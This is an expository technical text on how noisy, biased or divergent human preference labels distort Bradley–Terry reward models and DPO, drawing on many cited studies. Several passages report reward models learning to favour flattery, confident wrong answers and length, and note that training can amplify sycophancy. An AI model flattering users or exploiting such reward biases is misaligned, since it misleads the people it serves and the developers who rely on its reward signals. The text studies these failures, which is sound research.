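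Random clicking by half the annotators affects the labels differently from halving everyone's reliability. At a reward gap of 6, annotators with $\beta=0.5$ still favour the better response 95% of the time. If half the annotators click at random and the rest have normal reliability, only 75% of labels favour the better response, because the random clickers choose the worse one half the time, however large the gap.

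A developer would benefit greatly from knowing which of these workforces it has. Flips multiply the information each label gives about a small gap by $(1-2e)^2$, which is a quarter at $e=0.25$, so the developer needs four times as many labels. A developer who could identify the random clickers and drop them would need only twice as many. If the developer could identify reversed annotators, it could turn their labels round and would need no extra labels.

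### Balanced comparisons preserve the ranking

Although uniform flips distort the gaps, they need not change the order. If annotators compare every pair of $n$ options $m$ times, option $i$ can expect

$$m\sum_{j\neq i}\left[e+(1-2e)\,p_{ij}\right]=m(n-1)\,e+(1-2e)\,m\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}$$

wins. Every option receives the same constant, plus its expected wins without flips multiplied by the same factor. As long as $e$ is below 0.5, the options keep their order by wins. With balanced comparisons the fit ranks options by their total wins, so the ranking is right once there are enough labels.

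The argument also holds when the flip rate varies, provided that the rate depends only on the size of the gap and that a bigger lead always means a higher chance of winning.

### Sparse comparisons can reverse it

The guarantee disappears when annotators compare only some of the pairs. Let A, B, D and C have true rewards of 6, 5, 3 and 0, and suppose the dataset contains many comparisons of A with C, B with D, and D with C, but no others. With a 10% flip rate:

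| Pair | True gap | Log odds in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 6 | 2.18 |
| D over C | 3 | 1.83 |
| B over D | 2 | 1.42 |

The comparisons form a chain with no loops, so the fit can match all three figures exactly. Setting C to 0 gives A a reward of about 2.2 and D about 1.8. B is 1.42 above D, at about 3.2. The fit therefore puts B above A by about 1.1, although A is actually better by 1.

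A's lead over C is measured by a single comparison, so the cap of 2.2 shrinks it severely, while B's lead is split into two moderate steps that shrink less. Extra labels on these three pairs won't correct the order, however many are collected, and because the pairs don't form a loop, the error can't be detected from the log odds. If annotators also compare A with B directly, as often as the other pairs, the fitted rewards become about 3.0 for A and 2.5 for B, which restores the right order, although the gap is still too small.

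Language datasets rarely contain chains like this, since most responses appear in only one comparison. Responses are linked instead by the features they share, and the same reversal can happen there. Suppose a correct answer is worth 6 more than an incorrect one, and formatting has six levels, each worth 1 more than the last, so its full range is worth 5. Annotators compare correct answers with incorrect ones that have the same formatting, and otherwise equal answers whose formatting differs by one level. With 10% of the labels flipped, the fitted reward assigns 2.2 to correctness and five times 0.78, or 3.9, to the full range of formatting. It therefore scores the best-formatted wrong answer above the worst-formatted correct one. Real datasets may or may not be this lopsided, but a developer can guard against the reversal by including pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is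 better formatted.

### What happened when researchers added noise

For close pairs, a flip rate of $e$ multiplies the number of labels needed by roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$. Compared with clean data, a 10% flip rate requires about 1.6 times as many labels, 20% about 2.8 times, 30% about 6, 40% about 25, and 45% about 100. The damage should therefore grow slowly at first and then faster as the flip rate rises.

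*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) found this pattern on two tasks. Below a 30% noise rate, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained models still had a win rate above 50% when the noise rate was 45%, but their win rate fell below 50% when the noise rate reached 50%.

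*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced some labels with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, was 84.3% with the original labels, 80.4% with a quarter of them random, 75.7% with half random and 53.2% with all of them random. With two possible labels, a random one is right half the time, so making half the labels random would amount to a 25% flip rate. The study used finer-grained ratings, so this conversion is rough.

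Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons, and trained Bradley–Terry reward models of two sizes. In the smaller model, flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30% lowered accuracy on unaltered test labels by only 0.9, 2.5 and 4.5 points. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected responses shrank much faster. Wu estimates that it halved at a flip rate of 16% in the smaller model and 33% in the larger.

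Wu presents the steady accuracy as a failure of the usual test to detect bad data. The flip equation also predicts it, because uniform flips shrink a gap without changing its sign. On its own, a smaller gap would do no harm in best-of-N sampling. The equation doesn't explain the larger model's 33%, though. A perfect fit should halve even the smallest gaps by a flip rate of 25%, so the higher figure probably reflects the model's training, or the curve Wu fitted through only five noise levels.

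Other results from the smaller model are more worrying. With 10% flips it disagreed with the clean model on 11% of test pairs, and with 30% flips on 20%, though some disagreement would arise between any two training runs. The correlation between its scores and length also rose with the noise, from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% flips. At 50% flips the labels contained no information, yet the scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with length, so a network can have strong tendencies that don't come from the labels.

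Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the choices with the clean model. At a 50% flip rate, the choices were no better than random. But the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the choices were steadily improving.

Xu and colleagues report much larger drops in accuracy for DPO, which fits the language model directly to the comparisons. On HH Golden, where the chosen response is usually much better than the rejected one, a billion-parameter model scored 98.9% on clean test labels. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the training labels flipped, it scored 93.5%, 83.5%, 73.3% and 58.6%. If the flips had been uniform, a good fit should still have preferred the better response on such clear pairs. But the researchers simulated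 flip probabilities from features such as length, and reversed every pair whose probability was at least 80%. The network could therefore learn which kinds of pairs had reversed labels. Its accuracy fell almost one for one with the flip rate, which suggests that it did.

Their results for generated text are harder to interpret. On another dataset, UltraFeedback, DPO's accuracy fell steadily from 68.2% to 51.9%, close to chance. Another language model judged the DPO-trained model's responses against those of its starting model. The trained model's win rate fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of the labels flipped, but rose back to 64% with 40% flipped. Something other than the preferences in the labels must have contributed to those wins.

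The largest of these experiments, by Sun and colleagues, used a different kind of mistake. It covered more than 12,000 training set-ups, with six language models and two Anthropic datasets. The researchers used an existing reward model in place of annotators and varied its reliability $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10, which reduced the share of labels favouring the worse response from 38% to 5%. They trained small networks on 40,000 comparisons and measured how much the networks improved the choice among 500 responses.

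Bradley–Terry training performed best when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, its performance fell more than that of classifiers that take one response at a time and predict whether the annotator chose it. Changing $\beta$ only rescales the reward, so the Bradley–Terry model still described these annotators correctly. The drop must come mainly from the difficulty of learning from a limited number of noisy labels, and we can't infer from it how the method would perform with uniform flips.

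### Why mistakes on close pairs do less harm

An annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly will often favour the lower-reward response, mostly when the two rewards are close. The fit already allows for these mistakes. Uniform random flips also add mistakes at large reward gaps, where the formula predicts almost none. At a gap of 0.2, a 10% flip rate raises the share of labels favouring the worse response from 45% to 46%. At a gap of 6, it raises that share from 0.25% to about 10%. The formula predicts that many mistakes only at a much smaller gap, so the fitted gap shrinks.

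*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a large example of the milder kind. A 70-billion-parameter reward model was used to label 300,000 pairs of responses twice, once by always choosing the higher-scored response and once by drawing the choice from the Bradley–Terry formula. The random draw changed 33.6% of the labels. Because the changes followed the formula, they didn't bias the fitted gaps. If each label had been flipped with the same 33.6% probability, no fitted gap could have exceeded 0.68.

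The researchers trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used them to pick from as many as 8,192 responses, and recorded the best result as scored by the large model. With both sets of labels, that result grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this curve explained 99% of the variation with clean labels and 95% with noisy labels. A plain logarithm fitted the noisy results just as well. In their theoretical model, Bradley–Terry noise lowers the guaranteed gain without changing this form of growth. They suspect that noisy data needs more comparisons before the pattern becomes clear.

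*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) compared the two kinds of mistake at the same overall rate on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The learning method used comparisons between attempts directly, without a reward model. With clean labels, the average score was 262. With about 25% of labels wrong, it was 258 when the mistakes fell mainly on near-ties, but 70 when they were independent of the gap between attempts, with a wide spread between runs.

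In Yu's explanation, a correct label scores $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$. If the chance of a mistake at gap $\Delta$ is $q(|\Delta|)$, the average score is $1-2q(|\Delta|)$. A uniform 25% error rate halves this average for every pair, but errors near ties leave it close to 1 for clear pairs, which matter most for telling good attempts from bad ones. The halved signal still points in the right direction, so the collapse came from too much randomness in each update. With the same independent errors, a version of the method that also learned to predict comparisons from the spacecraft's situation scored 259.

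Mistakes on close pairs also do less harm when they do change the ranking. Choosing the worse of two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 loses only 0.1 of reward.

This advantage depends on having enough clear pairs. In another of Yu's experiments, a language model judged the attempts, and early in training nearly all of them were crashes. It compared crashes of similar severity with 53% accuracy, close to chance. The resulting policy landed 27% of the time, compared with 92% for training on error-free comparisons. Similarly, when Sun and colleagues paired only the two middle-ranked responses out of ten to each prompt, they often failed to get a useful reward model. Pairing responses to different prompts helped a lot because the gaps in quality were larger. However, their annotator was a program that scores any response on one scale, and people may find it much harder to compare a recipe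 with medical advice.

Two findings seem to contradict the claim that close-pair mistakes are milder. *Impact of Preference Noise* found no significant difference between three types of noise at the same rate. Wu reversed the labels on 30% of pairs and found far more damage when those pairs had the smallest reward gaps than when they had the largest. But Wu reversed every label in the selected group, whereas annotators who guess on close pairs are right about half the time. Yu's result requires the chance of a mistake to stay below 50% at every gap, and Wu's reversals break that condition.

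That still doesn't explain why reversing the clear pairs did so little harm. Wu suggests that the network learns mostly from close calls, but a reversed label on a clear pair contradicts the network's prediction and so should have a large effect on training.

### How many labels are wrong in real datasets

The experiments would be easier to apply if developers knew the error rate in their own data, but estimates for the same dataset vary widely. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators, and infers 10–15% noise. If every pair had one right answer and both groups erred independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used software that flagged 39% of the labels as suspicious. Their estimates for five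 public datasets ranged from 1.4% to 47.8%.

The highest of these figures are probably too high, because Pan and colleagues judged each response separately. A good response that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly. A more basic problem is deciding what counts as a mistake, since an annotator who picks the response with the lower reward may sincerely prefer it.

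Random mistakes can't push the error rate above 50%, except by chance in a small sample. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), human labels on two simulated robot-hand datasets contradicted the programmed reward 60% and 55% of the time. The researchers blamed noisy labels for their method's limited performance there, and showed on other tasks that performance dropped as artificial noise approached 50%. But if annotators contradict the reward more than half the time, they are probably judging by something that the reward leaves out.

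## Finding errors that annotators share

Many of the annotators' mistakes cancel out when they are unrelated, but a shared weakness biases every label in the same direction. Suppose response A is slightly better than B, with a true reward gap of 0.2, but B sounds more confident and every annotator adds 0.5 to its reward for that. The log odds of choosing A are then −0.3, so only 43% of annotators choose it. A has about a 5% chance of winning the majority of 100 labels and almost no chance with 1,000, so collecting more labels makes the developer more certain of the wrong answer.

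An error can shift the average even if only the careless annotators lean one way. Ghafouri and colleagues suspected that this happened with milder harm ratings. Because the Bradley–Terry formula can fit a shared bonus perfectly, a developer can't rely on poor fit to reveal it and has to use other tests, such as changing one feature of a response and checking whether people's choices change.

### Position

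Position is the easiest feature to check, because the developer controls the order. If the order is random and one position wins clearly more than half the time, annotators have a position habit. Recent human data show hardly any sign of one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports that the first response won 49.94% of about 137,000 decisive votes on Compar:IA, a French government platform where people compare anonymous chatbots. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues report an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3. The older *HelpSteer2-Preference* showed a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response, but Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

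AI annotators can be more biased by response order than people are. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second response almost exactly half the time, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

Position bias does little harm if the responses are shown in random order. Suppose annotators add 0.5 to the log odds of whichever response comes first. With a true gap of 1, the better response wins 82% of the time when it comes first and 62% when it comes second. The average is 72%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.94. Yu proves a similar result for learning directly from comparisons. If the order is unrelated to the content, position bias makes each update noisier but doesn't change its expected direction. Even when annotators as a group choose each position equally often, some can favour the first and others the second,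 which makes the labels noisier.

### Length and formatting

Developers can't randomise length so easily, because longer responses often contain more. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked visitors to compare chat models that AI agents had trained. The longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Part of this must reflect quality, because the lowest-rated model often gave very short answers, and 21% of its answers had fewer than 150 characters.

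Both groups added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model to separate the influences. Zilinskas and colleagues found that, of the formatting features, bold text had the strongest link to winning. An increase of one standard deviation in its use was associated with 27% higher odds of winning when they considered bold alone, 19% when they included other formatting, and 11% when they also included length and language. Length itself added 8%. The estimates for bold fall because long answers tend to have more bold text and lists, so the model splits the effect between features that usually occur together. Huang and colleagues got unstable estimates for the same features. Between their first and second rounds of voting, the weight on length rose from 0.17 to 0.39 and the weight on bold text fell from 0.22 to about zero.

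Even a stable estimate of formatting's effect wouldn't show that annotators are making a mistake, because bold text may sway voters or better models may also organise their answers better. If formatting were only a distraction, removing its influence should bring the chatbot ranking closer to results on tests of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this, and the adjusted ranking agreed slightly less with all seven benchmarks they used, though each difference was within the margin of error. They conclude that separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies the presentation while keeping the content fixed.

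In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to add length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness while changing as little else as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. On average across the features, people slightly disliked the additions (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), but a strong reward model tended to score them higher (+0.36). Lists were the exception. People evidently liked them too, since reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

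The reward models may have learned these preferences from weak tendencies in their training data. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, responses with jargon beat responses without it 54.4% of the time, and responses with lists beat responses without them 65.5% of the time. A weak tendency in the labels can have a large effect on such a test. If two responses differ only in jargon, a reward model with a tiny positive weight on jargon will score the jargon-filled one higher every time, although it predicts that annotators would choose that response only slightly more than half the time. The researchers describe the training choices as human, but Wang and colleagues note that this dataset also includes labels from language models.

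Attempts to remove a length bias can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, pairing a wrong answer with a correct one that was either concise (about 171 words) or wordy (about 477). The oldest model chose the correct answer far more often when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent this, chose it less often when it was wordy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting length alone can also shift a reward model towards favouring confident and flattering answers.

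### Confidence

People tend to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted an AI system's wrong statements 59% of the time when it stated them plainly and 34% when it hedged. In that comparison, the researchers had placed hedges only on wrong statements. When the system instead hedged according to its own estimates of uncertainty, which were often wrong, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

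*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" made people's own answers more accurate but lowered their confidence in the AI's answer. If annotators reward what feels convincing, they will rate the more useful response lower.

Fein and colleagues found that reward models strongly penalize hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, although a developer would want the opposite.

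### Flattery

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions. When told to put accuracy first, the model was right 81.9% of the time on factual questions in which a simulated user pushed back. It was right 59.6% of the time without special instructions and 8.7% of the time when told to flatter heavily. About 400 people then discussed policy or worked on emails with one of the versions. They rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. The flattering versions didn't score significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with users so often.

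Flattery seems to attract people when they choose between systems directly. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were more likely than the others to say that the AI they chose understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated flattering responses 9% higher in quality.

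By contrast, the people who judged Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten responses chose the flattering version only about half the time. They were reading replies to someone else's opinion, and flattery may work mainly on the person being flattered. If so, votes from a chatbot's own users will favor flattery more than labels from paid annotators who read other people's conversations.

Reward models learn the bias too. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. Written instructions may not prevent this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled pairs according to principles that discourage flattery, but the reward fitted to its labels still gave flattery a positive weight. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*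 (2026), when training changes the language model only slightly, the average reward gap between agreeing and disagreeing responses determines whether the model becomes more agreeable.

### Close pairs and hidden differences

Length, tone and agreement are all easy to notice, while factual errors can take work to find. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* argues that reward models overvalue length and agreement largely because annotators often lack the knowledge or time to judge the content. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, turns this idea into a formula for the log odds of choosing $a$ over $b$:

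$$\log\frac{P(a \succ b)}{1-P(a \succ b)}=\eta_{ab}+\beta_{ab}\,(r_a-r_b).$$

Here $r$ is the reward that annotators would give if they took in everything relevant and applied the intended criterion. The attention $\beta_{ab}$ is how strongly the reward gap affects their choices. It multiplies the gap, as an annotator's reliability does, but it varies from pair to pair. The default $\eta_{ab}$ is annotators' tendency to favor one option regardless of the gap, because of order, formatting or habit.

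Xing motivates the formula with an economic theory called rational inattention, in which people gain utility from choosing well but lose some for each unit of information they take in. The best trade-off leads to logistic choices, with attention equal to one divided by the utility lost per unit. Xing doesn't claim that the theory proves the formula for ordinary preference labels.

If 52.5% of annotators choose $a$, the log odds are 0.1. With no default and full attention ($\beta=1$), the true gap is also 0.1, so the responses are nearly equal. With no default and attention of 0.05, the true gap is 2. The second case could be a pair of medical answers, one of which recommends a drug that is dangerous to combine with another the patient mentioned. Few annotators notice the danger, so the votes split almost evenly. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a gap of 0.1 in both cases, and training a language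 model on the resulting reward does little to discourage the dangerous answer.

### How correct majorities can produce a wrong ranking

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most annotators are right about every pair. In Xing's example, A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and annotators have no default tendency. The table shows one version, along with the choices the fitted rewards predict if annotators compare each pair equally often.

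| Pair | True gap | Attention | Log odds | Actual share | Share predicted by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Something similar could happen when annotators compare three computer programs, A, B and C. B and C are almost identical, so annotators would easily notice a bug in C when they see the two side by side. A works differently and is better than both, but annotators would have to trace through the code to see that.

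With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128 and C wins 52. Because each pair is compared equally often, the fit ranks options by total wins and puts B first. The fitted rewards are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. B loses to A directly but ranks higher because it beats C 88 times, while A beats C only 60 times.

More labels in the same proportions won't help, but changing how often annotators compare each pair would. If they compare A with B twice as often as the other pairs, the fitted model ranks A first.

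This particular distortion leaves evidence in the comparisons. The log odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2, whereas a single reward would make them sum to zero. Xing found more of this inconsistency in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain, though pooling different people and prompts can also cause it.

### Why choices alone cannot separate reward, attention and default

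Suppose 60% of annotators choose $a$ over $b$, so the log odds are about 0.4. The true reward gap could be 0.4, with full attention and no default. It could also be 4, with attention of 0.1 and no default. Or $b$ could be better by 1, with attention of 0.5 and a default of 0.9 in favour of $a$, since 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. All three explanations predict the same 60% split.

The problem remains with any number of options. Any rewards and levels of attention fit the data perfectly if the default on each pair equals the observed log odds minus attention times the reward gap. Because these explanations make identical predictions, a larger neural network or more labels can't distinguish between them. Prior assumptions can favour one, but then those assumptions, not the data, determine the choice.

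If defaults can be ruled out, the majority choice shows which option in each pair is better, but not by how much, because any positive gap fits the data at some level of attention. In the example with A, B and C, a developer who knew there were no defaults could rank the options correctly from the majority choices, even though the Bradley–Terry fit gets the order wrong. Randomising the order in which options are shown removes the average effect of position, but not defaults due to length or tone.

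A developer can check whether annotators are missing a difference between responses by taking a sample of evenly split pairs and giving annotators more time, relevant sources or an expert's notes. If the share preferring one response rises from 52% to 90%, annotators probably missed a difference at first. If it stays near 52%, the responses may be close in quality, or the help may not have been enough to reveal the flaw.

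Response times may also provide evidence. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. The effect of a given gap on people's choices varied sixfold between participants. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap, so it indicated the gap's size in a way that a single choice did not. Response time may work less well for text, because an annotator who overlooks a hidden flaw can also answer quickly.

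### What low attention costs

Even if the developer knows the level of attention and there is no default, hidden differences take many labels to detect. Consider a test that must tell whether the gap is $+\delta$ or $-\delta$, with a chance of error of at most $\alpha$ in either case. The less the two cases differ in the labels they produce, the more labels the test needs. Xing measures the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a label from a gap of $+\delta$ and one from a gap of $-\delta$, which is

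$$D=\beta\delta\tanh(\beta\delta/2),$$

and proves that the test needs at least $2(1-2\alpha)^2/D$ labels. Since $D$ is never more than half the square of $\beta\delta$, the number of labels must also be at least

$$\left(\frac{2-4\alpha}{\beta\delta}\right)^2.$$

For a gap of 1 and a 5% chance of error, any method needs at least about 4 labels at attention 1 and at least 324 at attention 0.1. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels in the first case and about 1,080 in the second. At zero attention, no number of labels is enough.

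If annotators are evenly split on a pair because nobody can see the difference, further labels are little better than coin flips. Yet seeking out evenly split pairs is a common way to save money on labels, because under the Bradley–Terry model those pairs give the most informative labels.

### Many labels from a few people

The likelihood treats every label as independent evidence, but labels from one person share that person's habits. To see how much this matters, suppose $K$ annotators each give $m$ labels, and a developer wants to estimate how often people choose the longer response. Let each label have variance $s^2$, and let any two labels from the same person have correlation $\rho$. The variance of one person's total is

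$$m s^2+m(m-1)\rho s^2=m s^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right],$$

because there are $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances. Adding up $K$ independent people and dividing by $(Km)^2$ gives the variance of the average:

$$\frac{s^2}{Km}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

With independent labels, the bracket would be 1. So each label is worth only $1/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ of an independent one.

With 500 labels per person and $\rho=0.02$, the bracket is 10.98, so each label is worth about 0.09 of an independent one. At that correlation, 5,000 labels from ten people provide as much evidence as about 455 independent labels, while 5,000 labels from a thousand people provide as much as about 4,630. For a share near 50%, the standard margin of error for 5,000 labels is 1.4 percentage points, but with ten annotators it should be 4.6. However many labels one person gives, they are worth at most $1/\rho = 50$ independent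 labels.

Ordinary differences between annotators produce a correlation of 0.02. If annotators choose the longer response half the time on average, $\rho$ is the variance of their individual rates divided by 0.25, so a value of 0.02 means that those rates have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

The correlation differs between features, so a dataset has no single effective size. It may have plenty of evidence about correctness, on which annotators behave alike, and very little about bullet points. Uneven workloads reduce effective size further, because $m$ becomes $\sum_k m_k^2/\sum_k m_k$, where $m_k$ is the number of labels from person $k$, and a few very active annotators can dominate this figure.

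Developers can estimate $\rho$ only if they know which labels came from the same person. The Compar:IA data have no user identifier, so Zilinskas and colleagues could not test for this dependence. Their margins of error barely changed when they resampled whole weeks of votes. This result doesn't rule out the influence of frequent voters.

Shared guidelines reduce the differences between annotators, which lowers $\rho$, but any fault in the guidelines affects every annotator. We can treat the guidelines as one of many versions the developer might have written. If the choice of version gives every two labels in the dataset a correlation of just 0.001, the same formula applies with the whole dataset in place of one person's labels. Even a million labels then carry less information than 1,000 independent ones. This correlation can't be measured within the dataset, because all the labels shift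 together. To measure it, the developer would have to give some annotators a different version or use a second workforce.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* shows how labels might depend on the workforce that produces them. Annotators from one company mostly gave clear verdicts, while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, but the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, with smaller differences between responses. The researchers could have checked these explanations if both companies had labelled some of the same pairs.

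Letting annotators see earlier answers makes their labels depend on each other directly. Suppose each annotator would choose A with probability 0.7 when working alone, but copies the previous annotator's answer half the time. Labels that are $k$ places apart then have correlation $0.5^k$, and in a long sequence three labels provide about as much information as one independent label. Agreement between neighbouring annotators rises from 58% to 79%, so the labels look more reliable even though they provide less evidence.

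## What the fit returns when annotators want different things

Annotators can also disagree without anyone making a mistake. Suppose half the annotators for a science chatbot are experts and half are beginners, and they compare three explanations of the same idea. Every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, but the two groups have different rewards. The numbers below come from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), which uses them for two unnamed types of people and three unnamed responses.

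| Explanation | Experts' reward | Beginners' reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Simple | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| In between | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The dataset doesn't record who gave which label, so the reward model sees only the pooled choices.

| Pair | Experts | Beginners | Everyone | Log odds for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical over simple | 99.3% | 0.2% | 49.8% | −0.01 |
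| Simple over in between | 4.7% | 99.3% | 52.0% | 0.08 |
| Technical over in between | 88.1% | 26.9% | 57.5% | 0.30 |

Within each group, the log odds add up. For experts, they are 5 for technical over simple and −3 for simple over in between, and the sum, 2, equals the log odds of technical over in between. In the pooled data, the log odds for the same two comparisons are −0.01 and 0.08, which sum to 0.07, but the log odds of technical over in between are 0.30, so no single reward can reproduce all three shares. This happens because pooling averages the groups' probabilities, and the log odds of an average probability are not the average of the log odds.

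Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry models need not be a Bradley–Terry model, but the discrepancy can be very small. In their counterexample, the two groups disagree only about how good the best option is, and the log odds along the chain sum to 2.42 instead of 2.40. Some mixtures satisfy the formula exactly, such as one in which personal biases follow independent Gumbel distributions. A good fit therefore doesn't show that annotators agree.

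### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as one case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not given to the reward model. Other cases could include the day of the week, a passing lapse of judgement or the criterion an annotator was applying.

They tested the last of these on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset in which some comparisons ask which response is more helpful and others which is less harmful. They trained ordinary reward models on each kind of label and on both together, then scored 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52% of pairs, the one trained on harmlessness labels in 4%, and the combined model in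 25%. The combined model also predicted which response people found more helpful with 68% accuracy, compared with 50% for the harmlessness model, so it had learned a compromise between the two criteria.

To get this result, the researchers had to hide which criterion each label followed. In the original data, harmful requests mostly came with harmlessness labels, and the reward models learned to infer from the prompt which criterion applied. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. Disagreement distorts the reward only to the extent that the reward model can't predict it from its input. For example, if beginners phrase their questions differently from experts, a reward model can learn to favour simple explanations for beginners.

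### The fit ranks options by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked out what the fit returns when the context stays hidden. Let $P(a\succ b)$ be the share of all choices between $a$ and $b$ that favour $a$, and let $D$ be the distribution from which the developer draws the options to compare. The Borda count of $a$ is

$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\left[P(a\succ b)\right].$$

Their theorem assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly, and a reward that can take any value for each option. Under those conditions, $a$ has a higher fitted reward than $b$ exactly when $a$ has a higher Borda count.

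The reason is the matching of wins derived earlier for balanced data, which never assumed that annotators share a reward. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, extend the result to any $D$, with each option's Borda count equal to the one that the fitted rewards predict:

$$B(a)=\mathbb{E}_{b\sim D}\left[\sigma(r_a-r_b)\right].$$

Shirali and colleagues show that the ranking by Borda count also holds for DPO.

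If the developer draws the three explanations equally often, the Borda counts are 52.4% for the technical one, 50.7% for the simple one and 46.8% for the intermediate one, counting a comparison of an option with itself as half a win. The fit ranks the technical explanation first, although the simple one has a higher average reward and beats it 50.2% to 49.8% in direct comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one condition under which Borda count agrees with average reward. Write each person's reward for an option as the average reward plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, the fit ranks options by average reward, apart from some unusual distributions. An option with a higher average then has a better chance against every rival, so its Borda count is also higher. In the example of experts and beginners,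 the deviations are not independent, because the people who rate the technical explanation highly rate the simple one low. The condition also fails when some options divide people more than others.

If each person always picks the option they value more, Borda count ignores how strongly they prefer it. An option's Borda count is then the average, over people, of its percentile in each person's own ranking. An option at someone's 90th percentile contributes 0.9 to the average, whether it would change that person's life or is barely better than the rest.

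Siththaranjan and colleagues use this to construct an example in which the fit ranks the wrong option first, even though the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair. Everyone gives option C a reward of 2. Option B gets 3 from 90% of people and 1 from the rest. Option A gets 10 from 60% of people, all of whom give B a 3, and 0 from everyone else. The average rewards are 6 for A, 2.8 for B and 2 for C. In pairwise comparisons, 60% of people choose A over B, 60% choose A over C, and 90% choose B over C. The Borda counts are therefore 57% for A, 60% for B and 33% for C, so the fit ranks B first.

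Xing's example of uneven attention produced shares of 60%, 60% and 88% for the same three pairs. The annotators in that example wanted the same thing but struggled to see that A was better, whereas the annotators here see everything and 40% of them dislike A. The two datasets would be hard to tell apart, but a developer should respond to them differently, because extra time or expert notes would help only the annotators who had missed something.

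### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high-school students on university applications. The company asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This is slightly more convenient for most users but greatly harms those who need the money.

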